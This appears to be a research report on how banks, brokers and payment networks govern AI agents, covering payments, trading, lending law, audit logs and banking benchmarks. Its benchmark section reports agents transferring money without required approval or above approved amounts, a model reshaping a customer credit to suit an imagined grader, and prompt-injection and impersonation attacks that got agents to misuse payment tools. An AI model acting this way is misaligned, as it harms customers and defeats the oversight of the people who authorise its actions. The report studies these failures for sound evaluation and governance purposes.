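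Later coverage does not establish that the agents went live. Despite its title, AI News' *Goldman Sachs AI deploys Anthropic systems with success* (2026) opens by reporting that Goldman "plans to deploy" Claude. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *البنوك الأميركية تكثّف استخدام وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي في سباق لتعزيز الإنتاجية* still described a partnership to develop the agents. It included trading among their tasks, which would give them much more authority than the accounting for trades that Argenti had described. According to Constantin's *Goldman’s Marco Argenti* (2026), Argenti said in October that 12,000 staff were in the bank's first AI wave and that agents were turning developers into managers of managers, but this describes software development, not the accounting or onboarding agents.

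PYMNTS reported that Anthropic said in November that the ten largest Fortune 500 banks are its customers, but a bank can be a customer only because its programmers use Claude. Goldman could also be testing the agents on live work without announcing it. The agents were in development in February, based on public evidence, and their status since then is unknown.

Goldman was piloting an autonomous software engineering program in June, according to American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (2026). By November it had restricted AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management, PYMNTS reported. It had previously encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications. The restriction reduces the number of people who can create software that needs governing. BNY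 still encourages staff in every department to build agents, and relies more on the controls in its Eliza platform to govern them.

Chris Churchman, who runs Marquee, Goldman's platform for institutional clients, said that an answer with 90% of its facts right may be of no practical use, because the reader doesn't know which 10% are wrong and has to check them all. Marquee AI, a research tool that only Goldman staff can use so far, aims to trace every important statement to research, trading-desk commentary or an auditable calculation. This account comes from 华尔街见闻's *高盛的“AI实战”*, a Chinese article about a podcast interview with Churchman. The article also raises the questions of what an agent may do, in whose name and on whose authority it acts, and who answers for its mistakes. Goldman has not publicly answered these questions for its accounting and onboarding agents.

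### The six questions for both banks

In the table, "documented" means the bank has stated the fact in a filing or on its own pages. "Claimed" means the answer comes from an executive's remarks, a supplier or press coverage. No outside party has published a check of any answer.

| Question | BNY's digital employees | Goldman's accounting and onboarding agents |
|---|---|---|
| What may they do alone? | Claimed: look up payment data, prepare corrections, draft replies and implement simple code changes | Unknown |
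| Who approves the rest? | Claimed: people review corrected payments and replies. Unknown for code changes | Claimed: human oversight. The approvers are unknown |
| Whose credentials do they use? | Documented: their own. What these credentials allow is unknown | Unknown |
| How does the bank stop them? | Claimed: a planned offboarding process. The emergency stop is unknown | Unknown |
| What does the bank record? | Claimed: volumes, cycle times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. Whether it can reconstruct a single decision is unknown | Unknown |
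| What evidence of performance is there? | Claimed: faster checks and fewer open investigations. The error rate is unknown | Unknown |

A bank has little reason to publish the limits of an agent it may not have launched, so Goldman's blanks are not evidence of weak controls. BNY's blanks matter more because its agents already work on clients' payments. Rachel Lewis, BNY's head of payment operations, oversaw nine of these agents and thousands of people in February, so she can't have reviewed each correction herself. Naming a manager shows who answers for an agent, but a payment's safety depends on who reviews it and what the agent's login allows.

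## Payments and trades that a customer's agent starts

The agents at BNY and the Singapore banks act on the banks' behalf. A customer can also connect her own agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to her account and ask it to shop or trade for her. Her bank didn't choose the model and may never see what she told it to do. The bank controls only what the agent can access and whether to carry out its instructions.

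### A real payment in a pilot

Santander (2026) announced on 2 March that it and Mastercard had completed Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The agent bought a T-shirt in Spain, according to LBC's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent*. It paid through Agent Pay, Mastercard's system for making agents visible to the shop and both banks in a card payment.

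The payment went through Santander's live payment systems, but in what the bank called a controlled environment. The agent had to stay "within predefined limits and permissions". Santander did not publish the maximum amount or the permitted shops, or say whether anyone confirmed the purchase before the agent paid. It described the exercise as a pilot, not a commercial rollout.

The purchase was a consequential action, but the deployment was still a pilot because Santander had not yet offered the service to customers. A live payment can test whether the card systems accept an agent's request, which a simulation may get wrong, but not how often agents make mistakes when thousands of customers send them to shops the bank did not pick. Santander said it would move on to extended testing.

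Santander also described the payment as the first by an agent within a regulated banking framework. That can be true only of Europe, because Electronic Payments International reports that Agent Pay had already handled purchases with a Commonwealth Bank of Australia card in January and with Westpac in New Zealand in February. Mastercard (2026) announced another first in June, with PrivatBank in Ukraine. None of these announcements establishes how many customers can use the service.

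By June, Santander's merchant payments business, Getnet, had begun enabling shops to accept payments that agents start, according to PYMNTS's *Santander’s Getnet Plugs Merchants Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). This doesn't mean that Santander's own cardholders can delegate payments to an agent.

### What brokers let an agent do

*FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to live client accounts by July. The count, from an analysis by the trade publication Finance Magnates, covers eight brokers and two trading platforms, cTrader and TraderEvolution (Chmiel, 2026, *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*). The analysis sorts the connections into three tiers: agents that can only read an account, agents that draft orders for the client to approve, and agents that trade alone in a separate sub-account.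 None of the agents could deposit, withdraw or transfer a client's money. That makes theft harder, but an agent can still lose the money through bad trades.

When Interactive Brokers connected Claude on 1 June, clients had to approve every order, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. On 21 October the broker introduced Autonomous Trading, which lets a connected agent submit orders without the client approving each one.

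Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* requires the client to have an individual account without margin borrowing and to first make at least ten trades over two weeks in the mode where she approves each order. She then moves cash into an "AI Partition", a separate part of her account, and the agent can trade only with that cash. It can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks, and the broker slows down its orders.

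Those two weeks are a small supervised pilot for each client, but the requirement for passing is weak. A client qualifies by making ten trades, even if she had to correct the agent's draft every time. The broker also plans to accept an eligibility test instead, which would examine the client rather than her agent.

Robinhood, a US broker, also gives the agent a separate account. By default, the customer must approve each trade, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, but the customer can let the agent trade without approval. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can trade only in its own account but can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders. An agent trading with $500 doesn't need all that information, so this access doesn't meet the standard of least privilege. Robinhood does not supervise or audit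 the agents. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, equal to about 0.25% of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers.

At eToro, the customer sets aside at least $200 that the agent can use to open and close positions, according to eToro's *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade*. The agent's access depends on a digital key with permissions that the customer can revoke, according to eToro's *AI-managed portfolios with token delegation*. The broker's app store is riskier, as eToro (2026) warns that outside applications may place, change or cancel real trades automatically and that it does not review or approve them.

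Revoking an agent's access may not stop what it has already started. Interactive Brokers, for example, does not automatically cancel pending orders when a client disconnects an agent, so clients have to cancel those orders themselves. Suppose an agent places an order in the morning to buy 100 shares if the price falls to $40, and the client revokes its access at noon but doesn't cancel the order. If the price reaches $40 that afternoon, she will still buy $4,000 of shares.

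Interactive Brokers also warns that clients who link an AI provider, including a browser-based agent, give it full control of the account "without any controls or limits". This seems to conflict with the partition. The most likely explanation is that the warning concerns agents that work through the client's own logged-in browser. The broker would see such an agent as the client, so the partition could not restrict it.

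### How a delegated payment works

A well-designed delegated payment has six steps:

1. The customer connects the agent and consents by signing in to her bank herself, so the agent never sees her password.
2. She gives it a mandate that names an amount, a payee and an expiry date, such as up to $150 at one shop before 30 November.
3. The bank or card network issues a restricted token, a stand-in for her card number that works only within the mandate.
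4. The agent presents the token at the checkout. The bank authenticates it, and may also ask the customer to approve the purchase.
5. The bank compares the payment with the mandate and carries it out if the two match. (The section on Singapore covers similar checks on a bank's own agents.)
6. The customer can revoke the token, which stops later payments. To get money back for an earlier one, she has to return the goods or dispute the payment.

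Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes a working service that covers part of this. Robinhood isn't a bank, and Coastal Community Bank issues the card. The agent receives a separate virtual card number and can see only that card's details, settings and transactions. The customer either approves each purchase or sets a monthly limit. Robinhood lists no other settings, so the mandate has an amount but no payee or expiry date, and an agent given $200 a month for groceries could spend it on something else.

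| Question | Santander's trial | Robinhood's card | Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the agent do alone? | Complete a purchase within unpublished limits | Pay up to a monthly limit, if the customer turns approval off | Trade permitted shares and options with the cash in the partition |
| Who approves the rest? | Unpublished | The customer | The client, who submits each order outside the partition |
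| Whose credentials does it use? | Access through Agent Pay. The details are unpublished | A virtual card separate from the customer's own | A connection that the client authorises, without sharing her password |
| How can someone stop it? | Unpublished | The customer disconnects it or changes the card's settings | The client revokes access, but pending orders remain |
| What does the company record? | Unpublished | The card's transaction history | Orders and completed trades. Whether it keeps the client's instructions to the agent is unpublished |
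| What evidence of performance is there? | One completed purchase | No published error rate | No published error rate |

### The right price and the wrong shoes

According to Quartz (2026), Robinhood suggested that customers could use its card to have an agent buy a particular sneaker release when the price drops below a set level. Suppose Maya wants a new running shoe in a women's size 7 for less than $150. She gives her agent a card with a $200 monthly limit and turns off purchase approval. At 3 a.m. the agent finds the shoe for $139 and buys it. The shop sends a men's 7, which is about a size and a half too big.

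The bank had no reason to refuse Maya's $139 shoe purchase, because the card was valid, the agent had permission to use it, and the price was below her $200 limit. A bank normally sees the shop and the amount of a card payment, but not the shoe size. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that authorising a person or account is no longer enough, because every step that matters financially also has to stay within the customer's mandate. The bank could enforce Maya's spending limit, but not her instruction to buy a women's size 7, which existed only in her conversation with the agent.

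Who should pay depends on what went wrong. If Maya typed only "size 7", her instruction was ambiguous. If she asked for a women's 7 and the agent chose a men's 7, the AI company's product made the mistake. The shop is at fault if it listed a men's shoe as a women's. Someone could also have hidden text on the page to steer agents towards unsold stock, which would be closer to fraud.

The bank's record looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need Maya's conversation from the AI company, the shop's record of the listing as it stood at 3 a.m., and the bank's payment record. Even if each company kept good logs, Han's Verifiability Gap could still arise, because no one holds all the evidence.

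Robinhood's terms make the customer "solely responsible" for purchases that her agent makes on her instructions. The company has a reasonable argument, since Maya chose the agent and turned off approval. But neither she nor her bank can inspect the model, and a contract can't remove every protection that the law gives her.

### How payment rules treat the dispute

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and a card issuer can't raise that limit by contract. However, use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Maya gave the agent the card, so her bank has a strong argument that she authorised the purchase.

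She could instead report a billing error, which includes a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The shop would answer that it delivered what her agent ordered. Her claim would be much stronger if the listing was wrong.

If a customer gives someone her debit card, Regulation E generally treats that person's payments as authorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. A dispute over an agent's payment could therefore depend on when she revoked the agent's access. She should tell the bank as well as disconnect the agent in the AI company's app.

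Both US definitions refer to a "person", and neither mentions software. It is also unclear what happens when an agent breaks an instruction that the bank never saw. If Maya's agent had paid $180, it would have exceeded the $150 she allowed but not the card's $200 limit. The bank could argue that the agent had apparent authority, and Maya could argue that she never agreed to that price.

If the same purchase were made in Spain, it would count as authorised under the EU's second Payment Services Directive only if the customer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank. If she didn't, the bank would normally have to refund her by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the card is not always enough to prove consent. The directive does not settle whether general permission to buy a shoe below a certain price counts as consent to buy this pair. Customers can also get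 a refund for some card payments when they did not approve an exact amount, but only if the amount was higher than they could reasonably expect. Maya could reasonably expect to pay $139, so she would not qualify for this refund.

The directive also generally requires banks to tie the authentication of an online payment to a specific amount and payee, but when Maya gives her permission in the evening, the agent hasn't found a shop or a price yet. There are exemptions, but Santander did not explain how its trial met this requirement.

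Sales law may give Maya an easier remedy than payment law. EU consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. The exceptions include bookings for a fixed date, such as hotel stays. The United States has no general federal right of this kind, so there she would depend on the shop's returns policy.

A mistaken trade is usually harder to undo. If an agent buys shares in the wrong company, the client can sell them, but only at the current price. Card dispute rules don't cover any loss, and Robinhood's terms make the client responsible for it. Chmiel reported in July that no regulator had written rules specifically for agents connected to brokerage accounts.

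### Small payments and small errors

There is a good case for letting an agent make small payments alone once the customer has approved the payees and a total. Suppose it makes 60 payments a month of $3 each, and 2% are mistakes. The mistakes cost her $3.60 a month on average. If she spent 20 seconds approving each payment, she would give up 20 minutes a month to save that $3.60, assuming that she caught every error. She would probably stop reading the requests long before then. (The section on the Financial Stability Board covers approval thresholds inside a bank.)

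If a bank had a million such customers, they would lose $3.6 million a month between them. Few people dispute a $3 payment, so the bank might not find out. Chmiel reports that the Mills Review, a study of AI for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, warned that consumers who delegate to agents may stop challenging decisions made for them. A fault in one widely used model could also affect customers of many firms on the same day, since nine of the ten broker and platform launches named Claude.

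A limit on the running total helps more than a limit on each payment, and EU rules already contain one. A bank may skip full authentication for online payments of up to €30, but it has to authenticate the customer again after either €100 in total or five payments in a row, depending on which limit it applies. With the €100 limit, an agent could make 33 mistaken payments of €3 before the bank had to contact the customer. The bank would then only have to confirm the customer's identity, but it could also show her what the agent has bought.

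Banks can also look for patterns that no single customer would notice. If refund requests suddenly double among customers who use the same agent, the bank could require approval for all of that agent's payments until someone finds the cause. The bank must know which agent started each payment to do this, but an agent that shops with a customer's ordinary card number looks like the customer to the bank.

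## Lending: when an agent may refuse credit

When a bank's own agent refuses a loan, the decision is the bank's, whereas the customer, the shop and the bank can dispute who made the decision when a customer's agent buys the wrong item. The bank owes the loan applicant an explanation, and its other obligations depend on where the applicant lives and how much authority the agent has.

Suppose Amina, a nurse who moved to the country two years ago, applies for a €12,000 car loan. She earns €2,900 a month plus €600 for night shifts, but the bank's agent misses the second page of her payslip, where her employer lists the night-shift pay.

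### The agent summarises the file

At first the agent may only assist. A credit officer reads its summary, sees an income of €2,900 and refuses the loan because the repayments would take too much of Amina's pay. The officer makes the decision but relies on the agent for the facts.

If Amina had applied in the United States, the lender would normally have 30 days from a completed application to tell her the outcome under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to meet internal standards or that her score was too low. The reasons must also describe what the lender actually considered. "Income too low for the amount requested" would meet that requirement even though the income figure is wrong. Amina could still use that reason to challenge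 the figure and send in the missing page.

The bank must therefore be able to explain the officer's reason and trace the €2,900 to the page it came from. It should keep the payslip with the agent's summary, and it needs a way to correct the figure and reconsider the application. US model risk guidance excludes agents (the section on the United States covers its scope), but the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology the lender uses.

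The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation, so an agent that copies an applicant's income and debts into a form has a better claim to the exemption than one that describes the applicant as financially stretched. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

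### The agent recommends refusal

The bank now lets the agent recommend a decision, and the officer agrees with its recommendation to refuse credit. Her agreement may not be enough to make the refusal a human decision in law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered how this applies when a person makes the final decision but relies on an automated score. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

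The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have lost her protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

The ruling concerned a score from an outside company, so it doesn't settle how the law treats a bank's internal agent. But its reasoning suggests that a recommendation officers almost always follow could count as the decision, though the court set no percentage. If officers agree with the agent 97% of the time, they may be approving its work without thinking, or the agent may usually be right. The bank could find out which by asking officers to decide a sample of applications before they see the recommendation.

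The AI Act requires the bank to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, but it does not require them to approve every credit decision. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

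At this level the bank needs to explain both the agent's recommendation and the officer's reasons for accepting it. The bank's records should show which documents the officer opened and whether she changed anything. She should also be able to reject the recommendation without asking the team that runs the agent.

### The agent issues the refusal

At the highest level of authority, the agent sends Amina the refusal before any employee has seen her application. Under the GDPR, a bank may do this only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. When the bank relies on the contract or her consent, she can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

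The bank also has to give the applicant meaningful information about the logic involved in the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, and that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for most consumer loans. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation and a human review of the decision. This right isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so a bank can't avoid it by having an officer approve the agent's refusals.

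Amina's reviewer needs the original payslip and the power to grant the loan. If he sees only the agent's summary, he will probably repeat its mistake. The bank also has to check other applications, because if the agent missed the second page of payslips for six weeks, it may have refused dozens of other shift workers who never complained. To find them, the bank needs a record of which version of the agent handled each application and what income it used. Some of these workers may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and correcting the decision won't undo that.

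### India's guidance is now final

The Reserve Bank of India released draft guidance on model risk in June 2026 and the final version on 3 December. The June draft of *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) called for human oversight of lenders' AI models, including those that make automated decisions. This could be a human in the loop, a human on the loop or another arrangement. Lenders would also need a way to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including a kill switch, and people would have to review its decisions periodically for anomalies.

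The draft told lenders to consider how reviewers can fail through automation bias, over-reliance and decision fatigue, and to choose overseers with enough expertise to challenge the model. It also told them to review overrides, incidents and near misses, and to use the findings to improve their oversight.

The final version keeps human oversight, override and kill switches but sets no uniform standards for them, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. It has no implementation timeline, so lenders decide when to start. In exceptional circumstances, they may use a model before validating it, with suitable controls and approvals. The final version also drops the draft's fixed ten-year record-keeping period.

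The RBI's final guidance adds safeguards for AI that can use tools or act by itself, including human oversight and verification of its outputs, according to Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*. The draft had the board's risk committee approve high-risk models, but the final guidance gives that job to a senior management committee. The board still approves the overall policy. An Indian bank that let an agent refuse Amina's loan would have to justify its form of oversight, but the guidance would not necessarily require a person to approve the refusal.

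### Does a log of the agent's reasoning close the gap?

A bank might respond to these duties by telling the agent to write down its reasoning. For Amina, it could write, "Refused because a monthly income of €2,900 is too low for the repayments." Six months later, an auditor asks whether that was the actual reason the bank refused her.

If the bank's evidence can't settle that, it has what Han calls a Verifiability Gap. He divides the evidence into explainability, which is about why the agent acted, and reproducibility, which is about whether the bank can reconstruct the process. He writes explainability as

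E = ω × φ

Here ω is the share of the important steps that the bank's records cover, and φ is how faithfully those records reflect what drove the decision, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a bank's logs cover 80% of the steps but have a faithfulness of only 0.2, then E, the product of the two, is 0.16. Logging every step would raise E only to 0.20, while raising faithfulness to 0.9 with coverage still at 80% would raise it to 0.72. If the stated reasons have nothing to do with the real ones, E is zero no matter how many steps the bank logs.

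Amina's log could mislead the auditor in two ways. If one agent read the payslip and another made the decision, the second may have reported its reasoning accurately without knowing that €600 was missing. To check this, the auditor would need the payslip and the message between the agents. Alternatively, the agent may have refused Amina because of her short credit history and then written a plausible sentence about income. To test this, the auditor could rerun the application in a preserved copy of the system, changing only her income, to €3,500. If the agent still refuses, income was probably not the deciding reason.

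Han ran this kind of test on a simple credit model. He trained an old version on 5,808 past applications for home-equity credit and a new version on 7,745, with the same code and cut-offs. The two were almost equally accurate on 1,937 other applications, but they reached different decisions on 23 of them. The old version gave applicant 2270 a risk of 0.5580, above the cut-off of 0.55, and refused credit. The new version gave 0.5488 and referred the case to a person. An auditor with only the new version could not reproduce the refusal, and any explanation from it would concern a decision the bank never made. When Han changed three of the applicant's details one at a time in the old version, each change turned the refusal into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons for the refusal.

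A bank that rents a language model may be unable to reproduce an earlier decision. Han ran 32 invented financial cases through four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The second release's most common decision matched the first's in every case, but the later two matched it in only about 29 of the 32. The newest release also rejected the setting that reduces randomness in the model's answers, so an auditor who had saved the full instructions could not rerun them under the original conditions.

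The log is therefore worth keeping, but it is not enough by itself. Han wants banks to preserve the model, data, tool results, settings and messages between agents where they can. If a supplier won't allow this, he says the bank should run a model on its own systems or give the agent less authority. In Amina's case, the agent could go back to only recommending decisions.

Exact replay also has limits, because an auditor learns from it only that the agent is consistent. In another of Han's tests, a small language model gave identical answers and records every time it assessed 32 real credit applications. It approved all of them, including 12 that his older credit model had refused.

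Han's conclusion that unfaithful logs add nothing follows from his formula, not from any measurement of explainability. He tested stated reasons on a model with five variables, which is much easier to probe than an agent. The law may also require less than he does. Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the consumer, but it doesn't expressly require them to keep the model.

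### How agents can pass their checks and still discriminate

Even a complete record of the decision to refuse Amina credit would not show whether the bank refuses people like her too often. She arrived two years ago, so she has a "thin file", meaning little credit history. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from Santander's AI lab, simulates what can happen to such applicants when many agents each follow a rule that appears fair.

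The researchers simulated 200 credit agents and two groups of applicants with the same true creditworthiness. One group had thin files, meaning little credit history, so the agents' estimates for it were less certain, with a noise level of 0.65 compared with 0.30 for the other group. Each agent subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from an applicant's score, and a shared signal about loan losses made all the agents more cautious over time. Each agent also had to pass a local check that it treated applicants equally, given its own estimate of their risk. The researchers measured discrimination as the difference between the two groups' approval rates, which they wanted to keep to 5 percentage points or less. They chose that limit for the simulation, and it has no legal standing.

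Over 400 steps, the gap grew from 5 to 41 points on average across 20 runs. No agent failed its local check.

A smaller example shows how this happens. Three agents each assess five applicants with ordinary files and five with thin files. In both groups, the applicants' true scores are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The uncertainty is 10 points for an ordinary file and 20 for a thin one. An agent calculates

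adjusted score = true score − caution × uncertainty

and approves anyone with at least 55. After the bank reports heavy loan losses, all three agents raise their caution from 0.2 to 1.5.

| True score | Ordinary file, caution 0.2 | Thin file, caution 0.2 | Ordinary file, caution 1.5 | Thin file, caution 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48, refuse | 46, refuse | 35, refuse | 20, refuse |
| 60 | 58, approve | 56, approve | 45, refuse | 30, refuse |
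| 70 | 68, approve | 66, approve | 55, approve | 40, refuse |
| 80 | 78, approve | 76, approve | 65, approve | 50, refuse |
| 90 | 88, approve | 86, approve | 75, approve | 60, approve |
| Approved by each agent | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At first, the three agents together approve 12 of the 15 applicants in each group. Afterwards, they approve nine applicants with ordinary files and three with thin files, a gap of 40 percentage points. Every agent still applies the same cut-off to everyone and passes its check, but an applicant with a thin file now needs a true score of 85 to get a loan, while anyone else needs 70.

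This example and the paper's mathematical counterexample would both work with a single agent. The local check failed because it tested whether the agents followed a consistent procedure, but not how many people they approved. A bank that compared approval rates for each agent would have seen the problem. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the simulation as a case of shared signals and uneven data, and don't claim it proves a general effect of agents interacting.

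Checking each agent's approval rates would still not be enough if an application has to pass several agents in turn. Suppose a bank allows each agent a gap of up to 5 points between its approval rates for ordinary and thin files. Three agents check identity, affordability and fraud risk, and each passes 90% of the ordinary files that reach it and 86% of the thin ones. Each agent's gap is 4 points, which is within the limit, but 72.9% of ordinary files pass all three checks, compared with 63.6% of thin files, so the final gap is 9.3 points.

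The researchers propose a remedy called ARIA, a governance design that checks each agent and also measures outcomes across all of them. A bank would keep a register of its agents and a map of the data, models and signals they share. If the approval gap grew too large, the bank would monitor the agents more closely, then reduce their authority, isolate them or shut them down. ARIA also covers the bank's rules, how the bank updates them after incidents, and regular practice for staff so they can still judge the agents' work. In the simulation, the gap was held to 5.2 points by cutting the authority of a tenth of the agents and correcting the rest whenever the gap passed the limit.

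That result shows the remedy can work under favourable conditions. The simulated agents were formulas, not language models, and the control had immediate access to the exact gap. The researchers did not estimate the delays, lost business or bad loans the intervention would cause, and they say the size of the effects will not carry over to real lending. They also acknowledge that a bank testing its own governance design has a reason to find that it works, and they call for tests by outside academics who can publish whatever they find.

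The gap may also be lawful. A thin file is not a protected characteristic, though it may be more common among young people and recent immigrants. A lender can also argue that it has a legitimate reason to be careful with applicants it knows less about. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove liability for discriminatory effects from Regulation B. For most non-mortgage loans, the same regulation generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race or national origin. A US bank using ARIA to check for discrimination on those grounds would therefore often have to estimate each applicant's group, and errors in those estimates could hide part of the gap.

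## What tests and a trouble-free pilot can prove

Before a bank lets an agent refuse loans or release payments, it can test the agent in a simulated bank, where mistakes have no real consequences, and then in a supervised pilot. An agent that does well in both could still fail many times once it handles thousands of cases a day.

### Agents at work in simulated banks

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) and *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) test how well agents do ordinary banking work. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) and *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) test how well agents resist people who try to misuse them.

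| | τ-Banking (from *τ-Knowledge*) | Bank-World | FraudBench | FinVault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | October 2026 | August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Tasks | 97 requests from bank customers | 50 assignments at two banks | 107 conversations with fraudsters | 856 attacks and 107 honest requests in 31 financial settings |
| Tools | 14 at first, and 51 more that the agent has to find in 698 documents | Tools for accounts, payments, records and messages | 17, including card freezes, PIN changes and transfers | Tools that read and change each setting's database |
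| Scoring | Software compares the final database with the correct one | Software checks the actions, and an AI judge assesses the rest | An AI judge reads the conversation | Changes in the simulated business show whether an attack worked |
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 | Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Nemotron-3 Ultra and gpt-oss-120b | Ten, including GPT-4o, Qwen3-Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
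| Result | The best model completed 25.5% of tasks | Models succeeded in 34% to 55% of attempts | Agents stopped 49.5% to 64.5% of the frauds | 6.7% to 50% of attacks worked, depending on the model |

τ-Banking belongs to the τ-bench family of tests for customer service agents, which the software company Sierra launched in June 2024, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*. An AI model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent has to find the bank's policies, talk to her and make the right changes to her accounts. In one task, she wants to dispute a charge and raise her credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first, but many agents simply followed the order of her requests. In another, the customer claims that the bank has approved all her disputes, and many agents credited her account without checking.

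Finding the right policy was only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best model still completed only 39.7% of the tasks.

Scores have risen since. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update, puts GPT-5.5 at 37.4%. At the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Even the leading model failed almost half of the tasks. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so differences in set-up may explain part of the rise.

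A score also depends on how easy the test is to pass by accident. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent doing nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, because doing nothing counted as correct whenever the agent should have refused and left the database unchanged. τ-Banking is much harder to pass by accident. Agents that couldn't read the bank's documents passed only about 2% of its tasks.

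Bank-World is closer to the work of a bank employee. In half of its tasks, the agent can ask a simulated relationship manager for information and approval. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

In many failures, the agent read the right facts but then sent money to the wrong place. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns and charge a fee for each. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again, which usually left the customer $344.20 short. In 15 attempts at another task, the agent gave one of three business partners $165 too much, but a check of the total would have missed the error because the payments still added up to exactly $40,000.

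Some agents also acted without permission. Rupawalla examined nine tasks in which certain actions needed the manager's approval, and agents broke this rule in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they acted. They had no approval in 31 of these, paid more than the approved amount in five, and paid $20.47 too little in the other five. The manager had authorised one agent to transfer $43,650, but it transferred $51,800 after reading that its revised request was still pending. Grok never broke the rule, but an instruction to wait for approval was a weak control on the other three models.

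These results don't mean that the agents at BNY or DBS fail half the time. The tests give an agent many tools and unfamiliar tasks, whereas BNY's address agent does one narrow job. Bank-World also has weaknesses. Some of the tested models helped write the tasks, play the manager or grade the results. Rupawalla keeps the tasks private so that AI companies can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking his work.

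An agent may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In a trial version of one task, Gemini considered crediting a customer $204 in one transaction, then reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions" and split the credit into $121 and $83. The customer lost nothing, but the agent had acted on what it imagined a grader wanted instead of on her instructions.

### When the customer is a fraudster

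AgentDojo, a 2024 test, exposed agents to hostile instructions hidden in the data they read. In its simulated bank, an attacker could plant an instruction to send money. Researchers later found that defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

Yang and colleagues attacked each of 107 weaknesses in FinVault with eight methods, such as pretending to be someone in authority or asking the agent to play a role. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share of successful attacks among the ten models, at 6.7%. However, for 26% of the weaknesses, at least one of the eight methods worked. A fraudster can try all eight and needs only one to work, so the higher figure is a better guide to the risk. The models are older than those in Bank-World, and newer ones may do better.

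FraudBench tests whether an agent remembers what a caller has already revealed. For example, a caller admits that the money in her account is someone else's payroll, then asks to move it to another account in her own name. The transfer would look normal without the admission. The agents did worst against money mules, people who move criminals' money through their own accounts. Each model stopped only one or two of the nine attempts.

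For their main results, Pai and Xian gave the agents the relevant policies. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the policies itself, the share of frauds it stopped fell from 64.5% to 51%. Pai and Xian call the results preliminary because they ran each case only once and relied on an AI judge that can overlook an unsafe action. The test also included no honest customers, so treating everyone as a suspect would not have lowered an agent's score.

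### Why one success rate is not enough

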